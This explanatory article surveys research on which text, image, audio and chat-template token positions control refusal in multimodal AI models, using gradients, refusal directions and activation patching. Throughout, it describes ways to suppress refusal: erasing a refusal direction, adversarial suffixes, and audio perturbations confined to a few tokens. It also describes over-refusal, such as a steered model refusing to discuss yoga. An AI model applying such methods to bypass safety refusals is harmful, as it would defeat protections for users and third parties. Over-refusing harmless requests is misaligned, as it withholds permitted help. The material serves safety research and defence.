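# Which parts of a text, image or audio input decide whether an AI model refuses

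## How text, images and sound become positions in a model's input

An AI model refuses when it declines a request instead of carrying it out. Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could help someone do harm and to answer the rest, but models still comply with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones (over-refusal). A request may reach the model as hundreds or thousands of small pieces of text, image or sound. Several lines of research suggest that a small share of those pieces has most of the influence on whether the model refuses. If so, an attacker needs to alter only a few pieces, and a developer may need to monitor or repair only a few.

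### One request, about four hundred positions

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a front door, adds a four-second voice message ("This is my neighbour's house") and types, "How do I open this lock without the key? She asked me to feed her cat." A model that accepts all three media turns them into one sequence of vectors. Each slot in the sequence is called a position and holds one token.

A tokenizer splits typed text into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 262,000 entries for Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) lists 250,000 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni. Common words usually have their own entry, while rare ones break into fragments, so one word can fill several positions. The two typed sentences come to about 18 tokens, and the model looks up a vector for each.

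For the photograph, most versions of Gemma 4 use a vision encoder, a separate network that turns patches of 16 by 16 pixels into vectors. The model averages these vectors in blocks of three by three, so each visual token covers a square of 48 by 48 pixels. A setting caps the visual tokens per image at a value between 70 and 1,120. The default is 280 in Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* (2026), the documentation for the 12-billion-parameter version. At that setting, a photograph of the right proportions is resized to 960 by 672 pixels, which gives 20 columns and 14 rows of tokens. A lock that fills 96 by 144 pixels and is aligned with the grid takes up six of the 280 positions.

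The vision encoder can pass information between any of the patches, so the six tokens over the lock may already hold information about the rest of the door, and tokens elsewhere may hold information about the lock. Gemma 4 12B has no such encoder. A simple projection turns the raw pixels of each square into a vector, so each visual token starts with information about its own square only. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL places patch vectors in the sequence like the embedding of any other token. Its successor merges two-by-two blocks of visual features into one token and also adds image features to the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), so image information enters the same positions more than once.

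Sound is usually converted first into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the recording has in each frequency band at each moment. Qwen3.5-Omni computes one with 128 bands, called mel bins, from 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. An audio encoder then shortens the time axis sixteenfold, leaving one audio token for every 160 milliseconds. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the general design as an acoustic encoder, a projector that fits the encoder's output to the language model, and the language model itself. It also distinguishes audio tokens drawn from a fixed set, which can lose acoustic cues relevant to safety, from continuous vectors, which keep more of the sound but leave more room for attack. With either kind, each position in the model's input draws on all the mel bins, so a defence that works on frequency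 bands acts before positions exist.

Models differ a good deal in how much sound each token covers. The voice message takes up 25 positions in Qwen3.5-Omni and 50 in its predecessor, which used 80 milliseconds per token according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). It takes up 100 in Gemma 4 12B, which skips the spectrogram and projects raw 40-millisecond chunks of audio.

All of this then goes into one sequence. Markers show where an image or recording begins and ends. The *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a small model for text, images, video and sound, describes inserting each segment between such markers at its own place in the conversation. The chat template, a fixed set of tokens that separates the speakers, surrounds the whole message. In Gemma 4, one marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a further marker with the word "model" opens the reply.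 The user never types these tokens, but they occupy positions like any others, and the last of them is normally the final token of the input.

The request now fills roughly 400 positions in Gemma 4 12B. Typed words make up less than 5% of them, and "without the key" makes up less than 1%. The percentage of positions found to control refusal therefore depends partly on how finely the model divides pictures and sound. The same voice message could take up a quarter of the positions in one model and under a tenth in another.

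### Why later positions cannot change earlier ones

The network behind these models, a transformer, works through the sequence in layers, of which Gemma 4 12B has 48. After each layer every position holds a vector called its hidden state. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work as two steps, where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ on entering layer $l$:

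$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The first step is attention, which adds a weighted mixture of information from several positions. The model computes new weights for each input. The second step is a small network (an MLP) that works on one position at a time, so information moves between positions only through attention. The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at position $i$ uses only that position and the ones before it.

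The sentence about the cat therefore doesn't change the hidden states over "without the key" in any layer. It can still change the answer, because later positions attend to both sentences and may give the earlier one less weight. If the user had put the sentence about the cat first, it could also have changed the hidden states over the question. Order matters across media for the same reason. Gemma 4 12B usually receives text, then image, then audio, so its visual tokens have no access to the audio that follows them, as Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*.

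Some models relax the left-to-right rule inside a picture. By default, Gemma 4 12B lets visual tokens attend in both directions while text keeps to the rule, according to Hugging Face's documentation. A model may also make little use of the earlier positions it can attend to. Harwath and colleagues gave the same model 1,000 speech recordings, changed the text and picture that accompanied them, and compared the hidden states at the audio positions. The similarity between the states, on a scale with a maximum of 1, stayed well above 0.9 until layer 12 and then declined. For the first quarter of the network, an audio token's state therefore reflects mostly the sound and very little of what the user asked about it.

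### The first word of the answer and the refusal direction

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. These are the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Refusals tend to open in stock ways, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and Arditi and colleagues used this to estimate the chance of a refusal without generating any text. For each model family they listed the set $R$ of tokens that most often begin a refusal and added up their probabilities:

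$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in R} p_t$$

For the Gemma models of that time, the set contained only the word "I". The measure takes little compute and separated harmful from harmless instructions well in the small Gemma model plotted in the study, but it is only a proxy for refusal. "I'm happy to help" also begins with "I", and one reply in the study opened as a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. The measure is harder to apply to newer models such as Gemma 4. In thinking mode, Gemma 4 produces a reasoning trace before the reply, so the first token of output is no longer the first word of the answer.

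For their main result in the 2024 study, Arditi and colleagues examined the hidden states behind those probabilities. They ran each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At a given position and layer, they averaged the hidden states for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The direction of the resulting vector $r$ is the refusal direction. When they erased the component along this direction from every hidden state, the models stopped refusing most of a separate set of 100 harmful requests. When they added the vector, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These experiments give causal evidence because they changed the hidden states directly.

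The same study reports which token position produced each model's most effective vector. In nine of the 13 models it was the final token, in one the token before it, and in three the fifth from the end, which in the Llama 3 template is the marker that closes the user's turn. This is weak evidence about which positions matter, because the search covered only the template tokens after the instruction and could not have picked a position inside the request. Both interventions also acted on all positions at once.

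Later work suggests that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal, though it remains a useful tool. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and finds a different direction for each. Steering a model along any of these directions nonetheless produced much the same trade-off between more refusal and more over-refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness, read at the instruction, from one for refusal, read just after it.

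### Four meanings of "where"

"Where is refusal?" can mean at least four things, and studies that seem to disagree have sometimes answered different ones.

Which input position matters, such as the words "without the key" or the six visual tokens over the lock, is a separate question from which layer matters at a given position. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) gives a clear example, though not one about refusal. Image positions mattered in two models, but at quite different depths. Disturbing the hidden states at those positions strongly affected the output of Gemma 4 12B through layer 22, whereas Chameleon began to recover when the disturbance came at layers 8 to 11.

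A third question is which direction or component produces the refusal. Work on the refusal direction addresses this question, as do studies of single attention heads (the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights). The last question concerns positions in the output. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer, and Bach, Nguyen and colleagues later sought to explain why in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*.

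The subject from here on is the input position. Layers, directions and output tokens come in where they help to locate one.

### Three kinds of input position

An input position can be important in several ways. In the request about the door, the words "without the key", the visual tokens over the lock, and the stretch of sound in which the user says "neighbour's" could trigger a refusal. None of these is alarming alone, since many people lock themselves out or mention a neighbour. The trigger may be the combination, which a method that tests one position at a time can miss.

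The model assembles its decision at different positions, the template tokens after the message. These tokens carry no content about doors or cats, but they come last, so they can draw on everything before them, and the first word of the answer depends on the state at the final one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's assessment of harm is far clearer in the hidden states at the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn than in those at the tokens of the text it is generating. This is evidence of where a researcher can read the assessment, but a separate test is needed to show whether the state there also causes the refusal.

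Other positions push the model towards compliance. In this example, they are the tokens of the sentence about feeding the cat, which gives an innocent reason for the request. Honest users often supply such context. An attacker may add tokens that have the same effect, and these need not look like a reason.

One experiment by Arditi and colleagues shows all three roles together. In a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, they identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at the final token. On harmful requests, these heads attended mainly to the instruction. When the researchers appended an adversarial suffix, a string that makes the model comply, the heads shifted their attention to the suffix, and activation along the refusal direction at the final token fell to about the level of a harmless request. Random suffixes of the same length did not have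 this effect. The instruction therefore triggered the refusal signal, the final token collected it, and the suffix weakened it. The evidence comes from one suffix in one model, and the researchers present it as preliminary.

The roles can overlap, and a method suited to studying one may be of little use for another. A gradient norm, which measures how strongly a small change at one position would alter a chosen output, may be large at a trigger, at a template token or at a position that an attacker could exploit. The final token's state after the last layer always determines the probabilities of the first word of the response, whatever the request. To learn about refusal from that position, researchers have to show that the relevant information is present in earlier layers, or trace which earlier positions it came from.

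## Gradient measurements: where a small change would matter most

A gradient measurement compares all the positions in a request at once. The researcher picks an answer, runs the model forwards to get that answer's probability, then works backwards to find how the probability would respond to a small change at each position. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas deleting the positions one at a time would take about 400 runs for the request about the lock. The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it directly to a closed model.

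### How to measure concentration

Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$, the vector that enters the first layer there, and let $y$ be a chosen answer, such as "I can't help with that". For the whole input $x$, the gradient norm of position $i$ is

$$G_i(y) = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_i} \log P(y \mid x) \big\rVert$$

The gradient points in the direction in which the log-probability of $y$ rises fastest, and its norm is the rate of that rise. If the norm is 6, moving $e_i$ by 0.01 in that direction adds about 0.06 to the log-probability, which makes the answer about 6% more likely. A step of the same length in most other directions does much less. Chen (2026), in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, lists two common measures of sensitivity, the gradient norm and the change in a model's internal representation of an input after the input is deliberately altered. Two defences described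 later, Token Highlighter and Gradient Token Masking, use gradients to choose which positions to alter.

To describe how unevenly a whole input matters, researchers often square the norms. The gradient energy of a position is $E_i = G_i^2$. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, turn energies into shares and then summarise the shares in two ways:

$$p_i = \frac{E_i}{\sum_j E_j}, \qquad T_q = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } q} p_i, \qquad n_{0.9} = \min\{q : T_q \ge 0.9\}$$

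Here $T_q$, the top-$q$ share, is the fraction of the total held by the $q$ largest positions, and $n_{0.9}$ is the smallest number of positions that together hold 90% of the total.

If an input has ten positions, one with a gradient norm of 6, one with a norm of 3 and eight with a norm of 1, the norms add up to 17 and their squares add up to 53.

| | Summed norms | Summed squares (energy) |
|---|---|---|
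| Share of the top position | 35% | 68% |
| Share of the top two positions | 53% | 85% |
| Positions needed for 90% | 9 | 5 |

Both columns describe the same gradients, and the concentration looks stronger in one only because the norms are squared. By summed norms, it takes nine positions to reach 90%, the same number as if all ten were equal. The gap between the two measures can be wider for long inputs. In a request of 400 positions, where one has a norm of 20 and the rest have a norm of 1, the top position holds about 5% of the summed norms but half of the energy.

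Which measure is appropriate depends on what limits the changes. Suppose a single limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the length of the change across the whole input, so that a larger change at one position leaves less for the others. To a first approximation, such a change can add at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i E_i}$ to the log-probability, or $7.3\varepsilon$ in the example. Changing only the top position adds up to $6\varepsilon$, which is 82% of the maximum. If instead each position has its own limit of $\varepsilon$, the maximum is $\varepsilon\sum_i G_i = 17\varepsilon$, and the top position provides only 35% of it. Reporting energy alone in effect assumes that the positions share one limit, which can be divided freely among them.

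### A concentrated gradient in audio

Fang and colleagues found that about 16% of the audio tokens in Qwen3-Omni held 90% of the gradient energy. They also found that changing only a quarter of the tokens made the model comply about as often as changing all of them (86% versus 87%).

If the energy were spread evenly, it would take 90% of the tokens to reach the same share, so the concentration is substantial. The 16% figure comes from adding up energy over a whole series of gradients, but the last gradient alone gives 24%. The energies refer to the raw sound samples under each token rather than to embeddings, so they describe the recording before the audio encoder mixes information across time.

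Changes confined to a sixth of the recording succeeded about as often as changes to the whole recording, which already worked 87% of the time. This does not show that the model's safety depends on that sixth, because confining the changes did not create a new vulnerability. The similar success rates suggest that most of the changes elsewhere added little, so a search for a successful change could take less computation. That matters to a developer because attacks that need less computation are easier to repeat.

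The result shows that changes at the high-energy tokens can be enough to cause the failure, but not whether they are necessary, so protecting those tokens may not protect the model. To test this, a developer would have to hold them fixed and allow changes everywhere else. If the success rate fell sharply, the failure would depend largely on changes to those tokens. If it stayed near 87%, many other changes could cause the same failure.

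A more basic problem is that these gradients measure how small changes make a compliant answer more likely, on recordings an attack has already altered to produce one. They show where an attack can act on the recording, and those positions may not be the ones that trigger a refusal of an ordinary recording. In the voice message about the lock, the word "neighbour's" might do most to trigger a refusal, while a quiet stretch has the largest gradient for a compliant reply. The same caution applies to gradients over mel bins, which matter for an audio defence described later.

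### What a gradient can miss

A gradient gives the slope at the current input, so it may not predict the effect of a large change. This is a particular problem for text, because replacing one word with another moves the embedding a long way, while a small step usually produces a vector that corresponds to no word. Recordings and photographs can change by tiny amounts, so a gradient norm has a more direct physical meaning for them.

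Gradients can also saturate, meaning that they shrink when the model is already confident. Suppose that a model can only refuse or comply, and that it refuses with probability $P_r = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a score computed from the input. The gradients for the two answers are then

$$\nabla \log P_r = (1-P_r)\,\nabla z, \qquad \nabla \log (1-P_r) = -P_r\,\nabla z$$

If the probability of refusal is 99.9%, every position's gradient norm for the refusal is about a thousandth of its norm for compliance, even though the words have the same influence on $z$ in both cases. Comparing raw norms between requests, or between target answers, can therefore mislead badly. Comparing each position's share of the total norm is safer in this simple model, because the common factor cancels.

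One remedy is to measure a preference between two answers. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GrAInS*, a method for steering models by their most influential tokens, take gradients of

$$f(x) = \log P(y_{\text{pos}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{neg}} \mid x)$$

where $y_{\text{pos}}$ is the preferred answer and $y_{\text{neg}}$ the dispreferred one. With a refusal as the first and compliance as the second, $f$ in the two-outcome model is exactly $z$, and the saturation at the output disappears.

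Saturation inside the network is harder to remove, and it can also distort the shares. For example, a request might contain two warning signs, $a$ and $b$, each with strength 1, and some internal unit might compute $\min(1, a+b)$. Either sign switches the unit fully on by itself. When both are present, a small change to either one has no effect, so both gradients are zero. A harmless word that slightly affects the answer by some other route would then hold all of the energy, and the map would highlight that word instead of the warning signs.

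The choice of target text can also affect the gradient map. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each predicted from the request and the answer so far. If the target is "Here is how to open the lock", some of the gradient at "lock" in the request may come from copying the word, which is unrelated to safety. Two refusals with different wording may also produce different maps. A careful study would average over several phrasings, or at least check that the map stays similar when the phrasing changes.

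### How much comes from the refusal target itself?

Even a stable gradient map with a well-chosen target may not show anything specific to safety. Most questions contain a few content words that matter more than the rest, and gradients may concentrate on those words whether or not the request is harmful. Measurements of this concentration on harmful requests therefore need to be compared with measurements on matched harmless ones.

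A study of over-refusal shows how much such a control can change the picture, though it concerns a different kind of gradient. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, wanted to know why over-refusal persists after training on correct examples. They took gradients with respect to the model's weights, which show how training on an example would change the model. Each pair of a prompt and a target answer gives one long gradient vector. They stacked 200 of these into a matrix, extracted its main directions by singular value decomposition, and calculated how much of the total energy the ten strongest directions held:

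$$\mathrm{CER}(10) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{10} \sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j} \sigma_j^2}$$

The $\sigma_j$ are the singular values, in descending order. The score works like a top-10 share, with directions in the place of positions.

Harmful prompts with refusals as targets gave highly concentrated gradients. That could have been an artefact, since refusals resemble one another and similar targets tend to give similar gradients. So the researchers built two control groups from one set of harmless prompts. One group kept its helpful answers. In the other, each prompt received a refusal drawn at random from the pool that the harmful prompts used. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over five runs:

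| Prompts | Target answers | CER(10) | CER(10) after subtracting the group's average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Helpful | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Harmful | Refusal | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Changing only the target raised the score for harmless prompts from 0.29 to 0.57, more than half of the distance to the harmful prompts' score, so harm does not explain the whole difference. But harmful prompts were still more concentrated when both groups had the same pool of refusals as targets, and they remained so after the researchers subtracted each group's average gradient to remove the direction its members share. After this subtraction, the refusal target accounts for only 0.08 of the 0.35 gap.

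Chen and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts and refusal targets interact in a way that shared wording does not explain. This seems reasonable, but the harmful and harmless prompts may have differed in more than harm. The refusals were originally paired with the harmful prompts but assigned to the harmless ones at random, so some must have fitted the harmless prompts badly. The harmful prompts may also have been more alike in topic and phrasing than the harmless ones.

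The result is only an analogy for input positions, because ten directions in weight space, computed from 200 examples, cannot show which words in a particular prompt matter. But the same design could be applied to input positions. A researcher could measure the energy of each position in three cases: a harmful request with a refusal as the target, a harmless request of similar length with the same refusal, and the same harmless request with a helpful answer. If the energy were as concentrated for the harmless request with the refusal as for the harmful one, the concentration would not be evidence of anything specific to safety.

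### From sensitivity to contribution

A gradient norm measures what could happen if a position changed in the most effective direction. It does not measure what the token now at that position contributes. Attribution methods try to estimate that contribution, and the simplest of them, gradient-times-input, multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by the matching coordinate of the gradient. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as a local, first-order method. Summed over the coordinates, the score for a target $f$ is

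$$A_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f(x)$$

The score $A_i$ estimates how much $f$ would fall if the embedding at position $i$ shrank to zero. Unlike the gradient norm, it has a sign, so it can separate words that favour refusal from words that favour compliance. When the gradient is at right angles to the embedding, $A_i$ is zero, although the norm may be large. Such a position contributes little at present, but an attacker could still exploit it.

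Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging over a path. The method starts from a neutral baseline input $\tilde{x}$, for instance with zero vectors in place of the embeddings, and moves in a straight line to the real one. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues use, the attribution for position $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (e_i - \tilde{e}_i) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha(x - \tilde{x})\big)\, d\alpha$$

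where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Adding up the coordinates gives one signed score per token. In practice a few points along the path replace the integral, and five were enough for their experiments on text.

The unit with two warning signs shows the benefit of averaging the gradient along a path. As $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0, the output climbs until the halfway point and then stays at 1. The average gradient is 0.5 for each sign, so each receives a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the full rise in the output. Gradient-times-input gives both signs zero. However, the averaged scores depend on the baseline. An input made of zero vectors is unlike anything the model was trained on, and the model may behave oddly along the path.

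Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, compared three attribution methods on refusals by Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote prompts that sound dangerous but are not, such as a question about strangling a tangle of Christmas lights, and labelled the words likely to cause a refusal. They scored each method by how well the tokens it highlighted matched the labels. SHAP, which estimates a word's average effect across many combinations of the other words, scored 0.82. Integrated gradients scored 0.76, and masking one token at a time scored 0.71.

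These figures measure how well each method matches people's expectations about triggers, which may differ from the model's actual triggers. If a model refused because of "tangled", a method that correctly identified that word would score lower. Masking, the only one of the three that directly tests the effect of each single token, agreed least with the labels. This may be because the labels differ from the model's actual triggers, but masking may also have missed triggers that work in combination.

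### Testing an attribution by deletion

An attribution is faithful if the positions it scores highest are the ones the output depends on. Researchers usually test this by removing positions from highest score to lowest and recording how the probability of the original answer falls. If the ranking is faithful, the probability drops steeply at the start. An insertion test starts from a blanked input and restores the highest-scoring positions first, so a faithful ranking makes the probability recover quickly. The area under each probability curve summarizes the result as one number.

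Published scores are hard to compare because the details of the tests vary. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at each step and counts how often the model's prediction flips, so a larger area under the curve is better for deletion. When the curve tracks the probability of the original answer, a smaller area is better. Counting flips has some appeal for studying refusal, because a fall in the probability of refusing from 99.9% to 90% may not change the model's behaviour.

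Nguyen and colleagues tested signed scores on questions about common misconceptions, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores made the models favour the preferred answer more strongly, and removing those with the most positive scores had the opposite effect. This supports both the signs and the ranking of the scores, but the test did not cover refusals.

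Deletion can also mislead, because it creates inputs that the model may never have seen. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* warns that the results depend on whether the tester masks a token or replaces it, and that deleting a token can shift the input away from normal text. Removing "without the key" from the typed question leaves an ordinary question about a lock, but removing only "key" leaves a broken phrase, and the answer might change just because the phrase is broken. Deleting one position at a time also fails on the unit with two warning signs, because removing either sign alone leaves the output at 1. A cumulative test detects the effect once both signs are removed.

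A map that passes the test for one model may not hold for another. This matters for researchers who might hope to study a closed model by using an open one as a stand-in. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares how different models respond to the same deletions. The median agreement was 0.451 for deleted sentences and only 0.168 for deleted single words. The tests included yes-or-no questions about a passage, a task quite different from refusing a request. Still, the results give little reason to expect that the exact words that matter to one model's refusals will matter equally to another's.

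### Ranking image and text positions together

Requests that combine media are also harder to analyse because a single ranking has to place image patches and words on one scale. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, found that existing methods tend to rank image evidence too low. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but neither of the two established methods shown ranked any image patch among its top ten tokens. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question took up much of the top ten.

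They trace part of the problem to reasoning. A model that writes out intermediate steps may draw on the image early and then rely on its own words. In another example, the important evidence was an officer's cap, which influenced the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". The patch with the cap ranked 164th out of 176 when only direct influence on the answer was counted. Following the single strongest path through the intermediate words raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to second. Similarly, if a model describes a hazard in a picture and then refuses, a method that counts only direct influence might credit the description and overlook the picture.

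The researchers' own method, VTRACE, adds up all the paths and then adjusts the balance between the media. It blanks out the image, the text, and both together, and records how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. Calling these falls $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$, the image's contribution is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

and the text's contribution follows by swapping $I$ and $T$. If the falls were 2, 5 and 6, for instance, the image would contribute 1.5 and the text 4.5. VTRACE would then scale the image scores until they made up a quarter of the total, without changing the order of the patches among themselves. In the example with the dogs, the full method put seven image patches in the top ten.

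Removing one component of the method at a time suggests that the rebalancing contributes less to the improvement than the indirect paths do. With image and text ranked together, the full method had an insertion score of 0.610 (higher is better) and a deletion score of 0.187 (lower is better). Without the rebalancing, the scores were 0.602 and 0.200. Without the indirect paths, they worsened to 0.470 and 0.273. These scores also somewhat favor the rebalancing, because it uses the effect of blanking on the response, which is close to what they measure.

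A method that does well on text can do poorly on images. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a method that also uses curvature, meaning how the gradient changes, and reports that it scored highest on all five measures of faithfulness in one comparison. In *Tracing the Evidence*, the same method had the worst insertion and deletion scores of eight methods on the image patches of MMStar, one of the paper's six sets of visual reasoning questions.

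Raw gradient norms also depend on the scale of the input vectors. If a model's visual vectors were ten times as long as its text vectors, and later layers compensated for the difference, a 1% change to either kind would have the same effect. But the gradient norm at the visual tokens would be a tenth as large, and the energy a hundredth. Ranking the whole request by energy would then place the photograph of the lock far below the typed words for reasons unrelated to its content. Gradient-times-input avoids this because the longer vector offsets the smaller gradient. With norms or energies, calculating shares separately within each medium is safer.

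None of these image results concerns refusal. The deletion test behind them blurs image regions and replaces question tokens with padding, but never alters the chat-template tokens. Other evidence suggests that the model forms its decision to refuse at those token positions, so a ranking could score well on the test and still be wrong about them.

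## Swapping internal states between harmful and harmless text requests

In activation patching, a researcher copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and sees whether the answer changes. This tests a large change directly, while gradients estimate the effect of small changes. The copied state comes from a complete, similar sentence, so patching avoids the broken phrases that deletion can leave behind. It also works at the chat-template tokens.

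### From a question about a bomb to one about a cake

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, used two questions that differ in one word, "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", and a small open chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The experiment had four steps:

1. Run the model on the question about the bomb and save the hidden state at every position and layer.
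2. Start a run on the question about the cake. At one position, replace the hidden states in three consecutive layers with the saved ones from the same position.
3. Let the model compute everything else as usual, and see whether it refuses to explain how to make a cake.
4. Repeat this for every position and every set of three neighbouring layers.

Copying the state at "bomb" had a strong effect from the early layers onwards. Copying the state at the next position, the question mark, did almost nothing in the early layers but had the strongest effect in the middle layers. The effect weakened over the following positions, then partly returned at the final token.

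The researchers then used 40 pairs of requests that varied in topic and sentence structure. They aligned the pairs at the harmful word and counted how often each copied state caused a refusal. The pattern was the same, and copying worked best in deeper layers at tokens farther from the harmful word. Hu and colleagues conclude that the harmful word triggers the refusal, that the model builds the decision at the tokens just after that word, and that the signal then moves towards the end of the prompt through deeper layers.

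In the question about the bomb, the token after the harmful word is also the last token of the user's message, so the peak might be due to the message ending there. Three longer requests, run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, help separate these explanations. In one, the words that differed were "identify" and "hack", followed by "my neighbor's Wi-Fi". The effect again began at the harmful word and continued at the tokens right after it, in the middle of the sentence. This supports the researchers' interpretation, although three chosen examples are not many.

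### What the design guarantees

Copying had no effect at "How to make a", and it could not have had any, because later words don't change earlier hidden states. If two requests share all their tokens up to position $i$, then

$$x_i^{(l)}(\text{bomb}) = x_i^{(l)}(\text{cake}) \quad \text{for every layer } l,$$

and copying replaces a vector with itself. An effect there would have meant a mistake in the code. The result does not show that these words are unimportant. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may happily say who invented it. To measure the influence of "make", a researcher would need a pair of requests that differ at that word.

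Other parts of the result also follow from the design. Copying the state at the harmful word before the first layer has the same effect as replacing "cake" with "bomb" in the prompt, so the model refuses if it refused the original harmful request. The question mark enters the first layer as the same vector in both runs, so copying it there changes nothing. Copying the final token's state after the last layer reproduces the start of the refusal. The informative results come from the middle layers, at positions after the harmful word.

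### Similar results in other models

*Refusal mechanisms* describes earlier experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, with 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...". Copying internal states between them had a strong effect at the object in early layers and at the last token in late layers, as expected. It also had an effect in layers 5 to 15 at a chat-template bracket, which comes after the full stop. In this model, the middle peak was therefore two tokens after the harmful word.

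When the researchers copied the state at this bracket in layer 9, the model refused to explain how to make a pie and treated the pie as a harmful or illegal item. The reply was still about a pie, so the copied state carried a signal of harm without replacing the topic. Copying the early state at the object does replace the topic.

In *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*, Adewuyi found an effect at three similar places in Gemma 2. The middle one was the full stop right after the object, in layers 8 to 15.

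The pattern may also depend on how a developer trains the model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026) trained three base models to refuse, with three methods each, and then patched their layers and components. In Llama-3.1-8B, after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, an attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. After training on examples with written-out reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect. These measurements cover layers and components, but the important input positions could also shift with training.

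### Comparing an early position with the final token

Hu and colleagues compared the position just after the harmful word with the final token, using 160 pairs and two models with 3 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, copying three layers at the position after the harmful word caused a refusal in more than 60% of pairs at best, compared with about 30% at the final token. When they copied six neighbouring tokens at once, the final token did slightly better than the earlier position. They attribute this to overlap, since the window at the final token extends backwards and the prompts were short. In Qwen's chat template, five tokens follow the user's message, so a window of six reaches back to the question mark.

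They argue from these results that safety methods should not rely on the final token alone, and they built SALO, a detector that reads many positions. But the comparison is not quite even, because a state copied just after the harmful word can influence every later position, including the final token, while one copied at the final token can influence only that position and the answer. In the remaining layers, the final token also keeps drawing on earlier positions whose states still concern a cake. A low refusal rate after copying at the final token therefore doesn't mean that this token normally holds little information about refusal.

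### Sufficient or necessary

All the copies described so far went from a harmful run into a harmless one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying a state from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the state is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the state is necessary to maintain it.

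The two tests can disagree when several parts of the model carry the same signal. Suppose that a model refuses when a score $z$ is above zero, and that each position $i$ adds a contribution to the score:

$$z(x) = b + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

Copying position $i$ from a harmful request into a harmless one changes the score by $\beta_i$ times the difference between the two values of $\alpha_i$. Deleting the position's contribution from a request subtracts $\beta_i$ times the value of $\alpha_i$ on that request. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that these two kinds of quantity are generally unrelated, and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions.

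For example, suppose $b$ is −3 and each of three positions contributes 4 on a harmful request and nothing on a harmless one. The harmless request scores −3, and copying in any one of the three positions from the harmful request raises the score to 1, which is sufficient for the model to refuse. The harmful request scores 9. Deleting one position leaves 5 and deleting two leaves 1, so the model still refuses and no single position is necessary.

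*Refusal mechanisms* identified the six attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat that contributed most to the effect at the bracket. Copying these heads' outputs from a harmful request into a request about a pie produced a hedged answer, and doubling their strength produced an outright refusal. But when the researchers replaced the same heads' outputs on a harmful request with harmless ones, or removed them, the model still refused strongly. They concluded that other pathways could also trigger refusal.

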